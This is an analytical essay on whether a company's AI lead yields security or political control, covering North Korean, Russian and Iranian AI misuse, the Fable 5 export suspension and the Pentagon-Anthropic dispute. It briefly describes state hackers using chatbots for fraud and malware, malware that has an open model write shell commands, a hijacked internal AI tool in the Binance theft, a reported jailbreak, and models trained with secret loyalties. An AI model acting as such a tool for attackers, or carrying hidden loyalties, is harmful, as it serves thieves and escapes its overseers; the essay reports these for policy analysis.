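The monopoly gained the United States few political concessions. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, hoped the bomb would make Soviet diplomats easier to deal with, but a conference in London in September 1945 ended without agreement. The Soviet Union withdrew its troops from northern Iran in 1946 after American and United Nations pressure, though Iran had also promised it an oil concession. The Soviet Union kept control of Eastern Europe. In 1948 communists took power in Czechoslovakia, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin.

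The bomb may have had more effect as a deterrent. During the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, the United States moved bombers to Britain and supplied the city by air, and Soviet forces did not shoot down the transport planes. The Soviet Union also didn't invade Western Europe. But it was exhausted after the Second World War and might have avoided another war anyway, so historians can't be sure how much the bomb contributed.

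The United States also tried to bargain. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, it would have given up its bombs once an international agency controlled nuclear technology, and no country could have vetoed punishment for violations. Stalin expected the United States and its allies to outvote him. The Soviet Union, which by then had made its own bomb a top priority, rejected the plan. A four-year lead therefore did not produce the kind of agreement that the entente strategy is meant to bring about.

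The American nuclear monopoly might not have been decisive even if American leaders had been willing to use it. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann argued for threatening or launching a nuclear attack before the Soviet Union had the bomb, but the United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and 13 a year later. In the discussion under Grace's summary, one reader thought that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking early. Another pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942.

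The comparison with the atomic bomb suggests that a lead of a few months is unlikely to bring political control. The comparison is imperfect, though, and a lead in AI could be more useful in some respects. AI may speed up its own development, which a bomb cannot do, so an AI lead could grow in a way that the nuclear lead did not. AI can also protect people by repairing software, whereas the bomb protected them only by threatening to kill others.

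A company's lead in AI is in some respects weaker than the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949. China already has models good enough for many military uses, whereas the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs during those four years. American AI companies sell their models around the world, while the American government owned every bomb and sold none. A lost lead would also be harder to notice. American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet test within days, but China could use a stolen model for months without leaving a comparable trace.

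## North Korea, Russia and Iran

North Korea, Russia and Iran have no developer near the frontier, so American companies are much further ahead of them than of China. If a lead alone could hold hostile states back, it should work best against these three. North Korea is the clearest test because it is poor, isolated and under heavy sanctions, yet the FBI blames North Korean hackers for the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, in October 2026.

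### Research in North Korea

North Korea's best-known AI centre is the AI Technology Research Institute at Kim Il Sung University in Pyongyang. It aims to use the technology behind ChatGPT "to even replace people's intellectual labor", according to The Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Ventures into AI*. Its finished products are more modest and include Ryongma, a translation program for seven foreign languages that has come with North Korean smartphones since 2021, as KBS World's *Bắc Triều Tiên cử các chuyên gia* reports.

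*North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026), published by 38 North, a project of the Stimson Center in Washington, cites reports of a new Research Center 227 under the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the intelligence agency behind much of North Korea's hacking. The unit seems to combine research at home with skills that North Koreans learn in jobs abroad.

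Researchers in North Korea published 161 AI articles from 2017 to 2023, compared with about 511,000 from the United States and 860,000 from China. Daum's *Despite ban, North Korea's global AI collaborations grow* gives these figures and notes that they leave out North Korea's domestic journals. Even if the true number were ten times as high, it would be a tiny fraction of the American or Chinese total.

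UN sanctions restrict both equipment and scientific cooperation. The university institute's director, Kim Kwang Hyok, acknowledged in July 2025 that the sanctions created "significant obstacles" to working with foreigners on AI, according to The Moscow Times (2025). A South Korean research centre, the Institute for National Security Strategy, has found rapid advances despite the sanctions on chips, according to the Human Rights Foundation's newsletter. The centre studied recent publications, which are better evidence of what researchers are working on than of what they can build at scale.

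Electricity is short too. By South Korean estimates, the North generates roughly 25 terawatt-hours a year, an average of less than three gigawatts. A one-gigawatt data centre would use more than a third of that. But DeepSeek's V3 needed only about 2.8 million chip-hours to train. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, that comes to about 4 gigawatt-hours, less than a five-thousandth of North Korea's yearly output. North Korea therefore has enough electricity to train a similar model, but it would have to find the chips and people who know how to use thousands of them together.

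### The Fountain of Wisdom chatbot

At an exhibition in Pyongyang from 19 to 30 October 2026, the institute and a local software company, Phurunhanul, showed a chatbot called Fountain of Wisdom. Martyn Williams of 38 North analysed footage that state television broadcast on 17 November. He thinks Fountain of Wisdom is the first chatbot that North Korea's state media have promoted.

The chatbot translates and answers questions about science and technology in Korean and English. A *classifier*, a program that sorts questions by type, seems to check each question before it reaches the model. In the demonstration, it labelled one question "factual knowledge". Williams thinks the same program could filter out forbidden subjects. An on-screen warning tells users not to ask about politics or anything "uncultured", which suggests that the model can answer such questions. Exame's *Coreia do Norte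 apresenta chatbot que proíbe perguntas sobre política* (2026) adds that the list of past questions included one about Unity, a tool for making video games, and another about what to take for a headache.

A banner at the exhibition advertised a generative AI model in "our style", a phrase that North Koreans use for things developed at home. Williams considers it more likely that the developers started from an American or Chinese open-weight model, such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Reuters report in Dunya News' *North Korea shows off AI chatbot at IT exhibition* (2026). He has not identified the model. Tom's Hardware's *North Korea shows off new 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot* lists four possibilities:

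- The developers trained a model of their own.
- They took an open model and trained it further on their own data.
- They built a system that retrieves answers from approved documents.
- They gave an existing model instructions and put a new interface on it.

Only the first would show that North Korea can train a large language model. The others take far less computing power, and New Atlas' *North Korea launches its own chatbot known as Fountain of Wisdom* quotes 38 North as saying that some open-weight models run on "modest PCs", though with poorer results. North Korea has not disclosed the chatbot's hardware or whether the public can use it. The demonstration is therefore weak evidence that North Korea can build models. If Williams is right, a foreign company did the most difficult part and gave away the result.

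### Remote workers and hackers

North Korea gains far more from using foreign models than from its own research. It has sent thousands of IT workers to take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities, and much of their pay goes to the government. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that some of them used Claude to invent identities, pass interviews and do the work, and that many could not write code or communicate professionally in English without it. Previously the government had to train such workers for years, which limited how many it could place.

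38 North describes a worker who, during a job interview by video call, copied the live subtitles into a language model and used its answers to reply to technical questions. On the same day, about 20 other companies showed interest in hiring him, all for jobs in AI development. This is a single case from an investigator's unpublished notes, but it shows how one person can pursue many jobs at once. Some workers also have orders to steal their employers' technology, so a job at an AI company can bring in both money and know-how. From the third quarter of 2025, workers used faked images and altered voices more often.

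Google reported in January 2025 that North Korean groups had asked its Gemini model for help with malicious code and research on targets, and had used it to draft cover letters. Google saw state hackers working faster with AI in early 2025 but did not find them developing new kinds of attack. Lee (2025), in *North Korean hackers used ChatGPT to help forge deepfake ID*, reports that a suspected state group made a fake military identity document to attack a target in South Korea.

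Anthropic blocked the accounts it found and passed its findings to the authorities, and OpenAI banned accounts linked to North Korea in February 2025. Soon after OpenAI's ban, a North Korean propaganda outlet released a video of scholars learning about ChatGPT (Jung, *North Korea shows signs of ramping up ChatGPT use*, 2025). The footage may predate the ban. But in December 2025, Park Min-ju, a South Korean professor, still thought it "highly likely" that North Korea was using ChatGPT under surveillance to train hackers (Korea JoongAng Daily, *North using generative AI to train hackers, conduct research, experts say*, 2025).

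Closing an account stops the user's work on it and can produce useful warnings for employers, but there is little public evidence that closures have driven many North Korean IT workers out of their jobs. Many of these workers live in China or Russia and connect through laptops that accomplices keep in American homes, so they can look like American customers when they sign up again. Most also do ordinary programming, for which an open-weight model is often good enough.

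At least one hacking group seems to be preparing to do without American services. In August 2026 the South Korean security firm Genians reported that Kimsuky, a North Korean espionage group, had set up tools to run language models on its own machines and search documents with them. The group could use these to examine stolen files without sending them to an outside company, according to NDTV's *North Korean Hackers Develop AI Tools To Automate Cyberattacks*. Genians also found Cursor, a commercial AI coding tool, on the same infrastructure. Nobody has independently verified these findings, and they show preparation more than successful attacks. But if they are right, no AI company can see what Kimsuky does with those local models or switch them off.

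### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Binance published a preliminary report on 3 November, which The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises. By its account, the attack took months:

- In June an engineer tried to install an AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered installer. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the hackers had already learned what he and his colleagues did.
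- In September the hackers posed as recruiters and gave another employee a coding test that contained malicious software. This let them into his work computer.
- On 20 October they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of two more engineers. One of these had permission to install software on Binance's systems.
- On 29 October they used that permission to run a program that reached the service for approving transfers, and emptied the wallets.

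The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean group that it also blames for stealing $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025. Two firms that trace cryptocurrency, Chainalysis and TRM Labs, also blamed North Korea. Kim Jong-un's sister called the accusation a "grave political provocation". Yeni Şafak's *FBI* (2026) reports that President Trump doubted the accusation even after the FBI's statement, saying "We don't know if it's North Korea". He named no other suspect. North Korea seems likely to be responsible, since the methods closely match those of earlier thefts, but no court has tested the evidence.

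AI's role in the hack is less certain. HeadTopics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews* (the headline gives the loss in Australian dollars) notes that Binance did not specify what its internal AI tool was or how the hackers used it. Companies often let such tools read files and run commands, so an intruder who took one over might be able to do the same. That would explain Binance's account, but Binance has not confirmed it.

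Other claims about AI in this theft are inferences. Nick Carlsen of TRM Labs says in The Straits Times' *North Korea’s hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills* that TraderTraitor's new techniques suggest it has made ample use of AI in its recent hacks. *Cyber Heist*, by Yaffe-Bellany and Volz, reports that Chainalysis saw thousands of transactions in a short time and concluded that the thieves had automated their laundering. An ordinary program can move money that fast without AI.

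None of this required North Korea to build a model or open an account with an American AI company. The AI tool that Binance described was already inside the exchange, and the hackers reached it by deceiving an employee. Blocking North Korean customers could not have prevented that, but tighter limits on what the tool and the engineers' computers were allowed to do might have.

Other companies froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, which leaves roughly $3.5 billion. The United Nations had estimated that all of North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts since 2017 totalled $3 billion, according to The Korea Daily's *Not just nukes*. If the thieves can launder most of the remaining money, North Korea will have gained more than that from this one theft. Binance says it stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attacks in 2026, so a company that stops nearly every attack can still lose billions.

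### Drones and missiles

North Korea advertises AI in its weapons, but outsiders have confirmed little. Kim Jong Un said in March 2025 that drones and AI should be "top-prioritized" in modernising the armed forces, according to state media reports cited in Fidelity's *North Korea leader Kim Jong Un touts AI suicide drones, early-warning aircraft*. That September he watched attack drones hit mock-ups of American armoured vehicles. In May 2026 state media claimed that a test had checked the accuracy of an "AI-guided" cruise missile (The Independent, *North Korea ‘admits using artificial intelligence’ in new missile test*, 2026).

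*Not just nukes* (Seo 2025) reports three assessments of the drones in North Korea's September test. Yu Yong-weon, a South Korean member of parliament, thought they probably had "rudimentary AI" that memorises the shapes of targets. Bruce Bennett of RAND said it was unclear how much of the flying the AI did and how much people did, and thought a mixture quite possible. He also doubted that North Korea could get enough electronics under sanctions to make the drones in large numbers. Hong Min, a South Korean analyst, saw signs of Russian help in the drones' larger warheads and better optical guidance.

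A drone that recognises the outline of a tank needs only a small image model and a cheap chip. The limits on North Korea here are parts, factories and perhaps Russia's willingness to help, so sanctions on electronics matter much more than which company leads in frontier AI.

### Who controls the supply

North Korea gets AI models, computing power and expertise from abroad in several ways, and a leading American company controls only some of them.

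| Route | What it can provide | Who can restrict it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American AI services | help with job fraud, code and deception | the company, by closing accounts |
| Open-weight models | models to run and alter at home | the developer, but only before release |
| Rented data centres | computing power without importing chips | the operator and its government |
| Russia | training, and possibly weapons technology | mainly the Russian government |
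| Chinese partners | joint research, and possibly technical help | mainly the Chinese government |

North Korea could get round much of its shortage of chips by renting computing power. Hyuk Kim, who studied North Korean AI research for 38 North, warned that the country could lease capacity from cloud companies and urged those companies to check their customers more carefully, according to hi-tech.ua's *North Korea is likely using artificial intelligence and cloud services*. He did not document a North Korean frontier project in a foreign data centre. The American rule of November 2026 covers North Korean companies too, but a small project could stay below its threshold of about 758 H100s.

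Russia has become a more important partner for North Korea. Their June 2024 agreement covers cooperation on AI, according to NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI*, and Kim Kwang Hyok has confirmed that North Korea sends students and researchers to Russia. The evidence on China is thinner. Some North Korean researchers have worked with Chinese academics despite the UN ban. Tom's Hardware thinks it plausible that Chinese companies helped with Fountain of Wisdom, given the two countries' close ties, but has no direct evidence.

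If Google stopped releasing Gemma, North Korea could still download Qwen, so one company's decision not to release open models does little to stop North Korea from getting models of ordinary ability.

### Russia

Russia has a domestic AI industry, unlike North Korea. The state-controlled bank Sberbank makes the GigaChat models, and the internet company Yandex makes YandexGPT. Some Russian companies have used foreign open models. Yandex started training YandexGPT 5 Pro from the weights of a Qwen model, and T-Bank, another Russian bank, built its own models on Qwen. Sberbank released its largest model with open weights in November 2025 and says it trained the model from scratch.

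Western sanctions have made chips expensive and hard to get in Russia, but have not cut off the supply. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had sent Russia 1,111 advanced Dell servers, worth about $300 million, in five months. At eight chips per server, that is nearly 9,000 AI chips, enough for serious research but far too few to compete with the leading American companies. Around the start of 2025, President Putin ordered the government and Sberbank to work more closely with China on AI.

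As far as the companies can tell, Russian state hackers have made little use of American services. In its January 2025 report, Google found only limited Russian use of Gemini, mostly for coding. It suggested that Russian hackers might be avoiding Western platforms to escape monitoring. An attack in July 2025 only partly fits this explanation. Ukraine's computer emergency team found malware that sent written instructions to a Qwen model, received computer commands in return and ran them on the victim's machine. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence.

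The attackers reached the Qwen model through Hugging Face, an American company that could block that connection, but they could have run the model on their own server instead. The American lead in models made no difference to this attack, since a free Chinese model was good enough to write the commands.

### Iran

Iran depends more on foreign models than Russia does. In March 2025 Iranian officials presented a prototype of a national AI platform that uses open-source software and should keep working if the country loses its internet connection. The Iranian company Part built a Persian-language model, Dorna, on Meta's Llama 3, so an American company supplied the weights even though the American embargo keeps Iranian companies from buying advanced chips legally.

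Iranian state hackers have also relied heavily on American services. Google reported in January 2025 that they were the heaviest users of Gemini among the state hacking groups it tracked. In October 2024 OpenAI reported that CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, had asked ChatGPT about the kind of industrial control equipment that water and power companies use. OpenAI judged that the answers gave the group little it couldn't have got from ordinary tools. That judgement is plausible for the models of 2024, but OpenAI had an interest in playing down the harm, and stronger models may help more.

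Hackers can expose their own operations by using an American service. In November 2025 Google described an Iranian group that asked Gemini for help with a program and pasted in the address of its own control server and an encryption key. These details helped Google disrupt the group's wider campaign. Closing accounts has benefits, but Google would lose such clues if a ban drove the group to a local model.

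### What a longer lead would change

A longer American lead would still affect these three states, because the free models they use lag behind the most advanced ones. If the present lag of about four months doubled, North Korea would get each new ability about four months later than it does now. The delay could help protect against attacks on well-protected software, a task at which Kimi K3 was still far behind the best American models in July 2026.

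One company's lead in AI keeps North Korea out of frontier development and delays its use of the most advanced attacks. The delay does not affect abilities that these states already have, such as writing convincing job applications, so it does not prevent North Korea's job fraud or much of its theft.

Most protection against those crimes comes from measures that don't require the best model. Employers can check identities in person, and exchanges can limit what one engineer's computer can approve. After the Binance theft, companies including Circle and Tether, which issue digital coins and can freeze them, helped stop about 45% of the stolen money from reaching the thieves.

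## Whether the company or its government controls the lead

AI companies decide who may use their models, but they have no army, courts or control over borders. Similarly, some companies that issue digital coins can freeze stolen ones but can't arrest the thieves. The fourth premise of the argument, that those who control the lead would use it to protect others, therefore depends on government officials as well as company executives.

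### What a company adds

The American government buys frontier models but does not build them. Companies employ the researchers, raise the money from investors and customers, and release new models every few months, a pace few public agencies could match. They can also see how people use their models, which is how Anthropic noticed the hacking group GTG-1002.

Most forms of protection need both a company and a state:

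| Aim | What an AI company can do | What takes a state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep models from rivals | refuse customers, guard the weights | license exports, bind every competitor, prosecute thieves |
| Defend networks | find flaws, watch for misuse | order repairs, arrest hackers |
| Deter attacks | supply AI to the armed forces | threaten sanctions or force, and carry out the threat |
| Reach agreements with China | propose terms | sign the terms and enforce them at home |

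The state seldom needs one particular company. After a dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, the Pentagon planned to stop using the company's products by 30 September and could turn to other developers, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*. But the Pentagon remained interested in Anthropic's Mythos model for its cyber abilities. A single company therefore adds most to a country's protection while only it has a model that can do an important job.

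### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It had the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, but more safeguards. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes the order.

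The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again after about two weeks, but both models stayed offline for everyone else for 18 days.

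Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The immediate cause was a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a jailbreak that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had found only a few minor flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

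Neither side published enough evidence to settle the matter. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). This gives some support to the view that the order was part of the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, though officials may simply have had no comparable report of a jailbreak in another company's model.

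The legal basis was also uncertain. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, without public notice, that it needs a licence. The department had used such letters to stop chip sales to China. But when a foreign customer asks Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only an answer crosses the border. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

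The department could argue that access amounts to export because customers can distil the model. *Harvard Law Review* finds this unconvincing, because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude finished software, even though a skilled user can sometimes reconstruct its source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a worldwide licence requirement on these military-intelligence grounds "without precedent". A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the department withdrew it on 30 June, before any court ruled on whether it was lawful.

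Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic got its models back after agreeing to give federal authorities new frontier models to test before release and to assign research teams to government priorities. When Lutnick allowed the partial return of Mythos 5, he reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

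The American government can therefore halt sales of a company's best model within hours. This is useful if a model is dangerous, and no company could do the same to its competitors. But the order also took the models away from people who defend computer networks, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift it. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not legally required to. Such a decision could easily have been wrong, and Anthropic had no quick way to challenge it.

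### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In an earlier dispute, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Anthropic thought current models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon held that a private supplier should not restrict military operations.

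On 27 February 2026, after the talks failed, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared the company a supply-chain risk. Military contractors then had to cut commercial ties with it. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that no American company had ever received this label. The Pentagon formally applied it under two laws in letters dated 3 March, and Anthropic challenged both decisions in court on 9 March.

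The courts reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled that the designation before her was illegal. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) reports her finding that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it. An internal Pentagon memorandum had cited the company's dealings with the press as a reason to raise its risk level.

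On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that a supply-chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude to refuse military tasks. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the Pentagon's version after delivery. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court still found the fear reasonable because Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

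This reasoning is a serious problem for the idea of a responsible leading company. Anthropic can keep Claude from doing harmful work only because it controls how Claude behaves, and the court accepted that control as evidence of a security risk. Seventeen former security officials made a similar objection in a brief to the court on 20 October, arguing that no company can keep its safety promises if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can get it blacklisted, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also thought the government could lose access to advanced AI it needs to compete with China because of the ruling.

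Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

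Anthropic said the designation could cost it billions of dollars, so its refusal is fairly good evidence that it would accept losses to prevent some uses of its model. But the refusal did not stop the Pentagon from seeking the same uses elsewhere. A supplier's restraint limits a government only if competing suppliers impose similar terms, or if the law forbids the use regardless of supplier.

### The voluntary accord of September 2026

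On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

The accord gives the government much less control than Lutnick's letter did. A company under commercial pressure could abandon its promises without breaking any law. The accord also does not limit the government, which could still send another letter like the one in June. It may still be useful if auditors publish what they find, because customers and investors could then see which companies had kept their promises.

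### How far Beijing directs Chinese labs

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work. Its exact reach is disputed. In 2018 Huawei gave American regulators a legal opinion that Chinese law did not let the government force equipment makers to plant hidden access points in their products. But a Chinese company that received a secret order could hardly sue its government in public, as Anthropic did.

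Beijing also regulates the content that Chinese models produce. Under rules from 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China must keep its output in line with "core socialist values", and services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment.

The Chinese government has also restricted where people and companies can go. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, for fear that they would reveal secrets or be detained by American authorities. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. In January 2026 the Commerce Ministry said it would review Meta's purchase of Manus, a company that makes AI agents, even though Manus had moved from China to Singapore.

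China launched a national chip fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024 and a separate AI fund of 60 billion yuan in early 2025. State money matters more to some labs than to others. Zhipu has taken investment from several city governments. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund run by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and developed its best-known early models with the hedge fund's money.

These powers do not amount to directing everyday research. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek tried, but after repeated technical failures it went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's only to run the model.

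Chinese labs also compete with each other and publish the weights of many of their best models. A government running them as one secret military project would probably not allow this. Public evidence therefore suggests that Beijing controls matters such as chips, travel, foreign deals and content, but leaves most technical decisions to the labs. Secret military work may be run differently, and Beijing could quickly take closer control.

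Both governments can therefore override their companies. The main difference is that American companies can criticise the government, sue it and sometimes win.

### The case for a government project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the American government would take charge of the most advanced AI work by 2027 or 2028. His argument, in Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, has four main steps:

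1. Superintelligence will be the most powerful military technology, and a lead of months could decide a war.
2. Private companies cannot protect it from a determined Chinese intelligence service. They would need vetting, secure buildings and physical protection that only a government can provide.
3. Executives should not command such a weapon. Once AI has replaced most of a lab's staff, a chief executive might be able to overthrow the government without anyone's help.
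4. Competing labs will neglect safety. A single project could use part of its lead to slow down and solve safety problems, whereas separate companies would first have to agree to do so.

Aschenbrenner imagined the labs merging more or less voluntarily into a joint venture that worked for the Pentagon much as Boeing does. He did not expect the government to buy them outright. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He wanted Congress to oversee the project and the Senate to confirm its leaders, because Congress as a whole had known nothing about the Manhattan Project.

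In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal, recommending a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by Gladstone AI, repeated the warning about security and claimed that the Chinese Communist Party had almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. It also concluded that such a project would be hard to set up and protect.

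Events have supported Aschenbrenner's second step better than his forecast of a merger. In December 2026 security at OpenAI and Anthropic was still too weak to stop leading state services. Washington has become much more involved, but through export orders, contracts and a voluntary accord. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. But his deadline has not passed, and a confirmed theft of a frontier model might quickly change opinions in Washington.

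### Merging the labs and the lead over China

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined the same question in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They thought it very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad, but tentatively believed it would do more harm than good.

A merger could lengthen the lead by pooling chips. If three American labs of equal size combined, the new project would have three times the compute of each one. At the rough rate of 3.25 months for each doubling of compute, the gain would be:

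3.25 × log₂ 3 ≈ 5 months

But if three equal Chinese labs then merged, the gain would disappear. Hadshar and Davidson think an American merger might well prompt a Chinese one, and that Beijing might manage its merger more efficiently. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could also slow the American project, and a few months' delay would cancel most of the benefit. China might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan.

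Even a longer lead might not produce more caution. In principle, a country that is far ahead has time to pause at a dangerous moment. But if politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it harder to approve a pause.

The effect on security is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer separate systems to guard and better access to government help, but it would also attract more serious attacks, possibly before its defences were ready. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate labs had. Hadshar and Davidson thought the government could instead provide or require strong security at several companies. That remains possible, but the companies' weak security two years later suggests Hadshar and Davidson were too optimistic about how soon it would happen.

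They also argue that a merger is not inevitable. Rising costs may reduce the number of developers but still leave more than one, since a market can support two projects if its revenue is more than twice the cost of one. Governments can also protect national security through contracts with several companies. Their argument fits 2026 fairly well, since several American companies still had models ahead of China's best that year.

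A later Forethought paper, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), sets out one possible design for a project run by more than one country. Shared control could reduce the danger that one government misuses the lead, but the partners would first have to agree on who could use the models and for what. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* adds that, if AI improved fast enough, the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice, even if nobody had planned it.

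### Power at home

Hadshar and Davidson oppose a merger mainly because it would concentrate power. Separate labs employ experts who can examine each other's claims, and competition gives the labs a reason to sell good models widely. A single project might keep its best models for itself and the government. Someone could also more easily train its models to secretly serve one person or group (*secret loyalties*), because fewer outsiders would have the skill to notice. In the worst case, a small group could use the project to seize permanent control of the country.

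If the government controls the lead, citizens could be safer from China but less safe from their own rulers. AI makes this danger worse because drones and software that always obey can replace soldiers who might refuse an illegal order to fire on a crowd and clerks who might refuse to compile lists of political opponents.

Aschenbrenner replies that the United States already has ways to control a government that has overwhelming force. The army could seize power today, but the constitution, the courts and officers' willingness to refuse illegal orders have held it back. He trusts these institutions more than the companies' own arrangements, which he says "collapsed the first time they were tested". He was probably referring to OpenAI's nonprofit board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

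Dario Amodei does not fully trust either AI companies or the government. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published shortly before the Fable 5 order, he proposed banning fully autonomous weapons inside the country and closing a loophole that lets agencies buy Americans' personal data for mass analysis. He also suggested that courts or a legal review panel have an off switch for autonomous weapons, and that anyone facing government action have access to AI as good as the government's. For companies, he recommended outside regulation and bodies such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its mission.

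Hadshar and Davidson think competition is a stronger check than rules inside a single project, because a powerful project could ignore or repeal the rules. They suggest making a leading lab sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It might also have to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute. These measures would keep any one lab from getting too far ahead, but sharing weights would also give Chinese spies more places to steal them from.

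The disputes of 2026 give some evidence about both kinds of check. Because Anthropic was a separate company, it could refuse the Pentagon's terms and tell the public why. A lab inside a government project could probably do neither. The courts also helped, but slowly and inconsistently. Lin suspended the government's measures within a month, but her final ruling took six months, about as long as the American lead over China. She also didn't require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. The Fable 5 order ended through negotiation, which favours companies willing to please the administration.

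### Who should set the pace

In September 2026 Amodei called for slower development of frontier models and said Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks why Amodei or any other executive should decide how fast the industry moves. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and had not delayed its share sale. He expects the company to revise its proposals whenever they become inconvenient.

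Karpf's main example is the evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth of what Anthropic's staff earned for similar work, he argues, many would eventually apply for jobs there, and if they earned the same, the money would probably come from Anthropic's investors. He compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

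This is a strong objection to relying on evaluators whom a company can dismiss. Karpf is less fair when he writes that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. In June Amodei had proposed compulsory testing by a government agency or government-authorised organisations, with power to block a model that posed unacceptable risks in cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research. He also wanted safeguards against political favouritism, which were missing from the Fable 5 order. Karpf makes a better point when he says that Amodei tends to support rules based on what Anthropic already does. Karpf would rather have regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission enforce rules aggressively and hold AI companies liable for harm.

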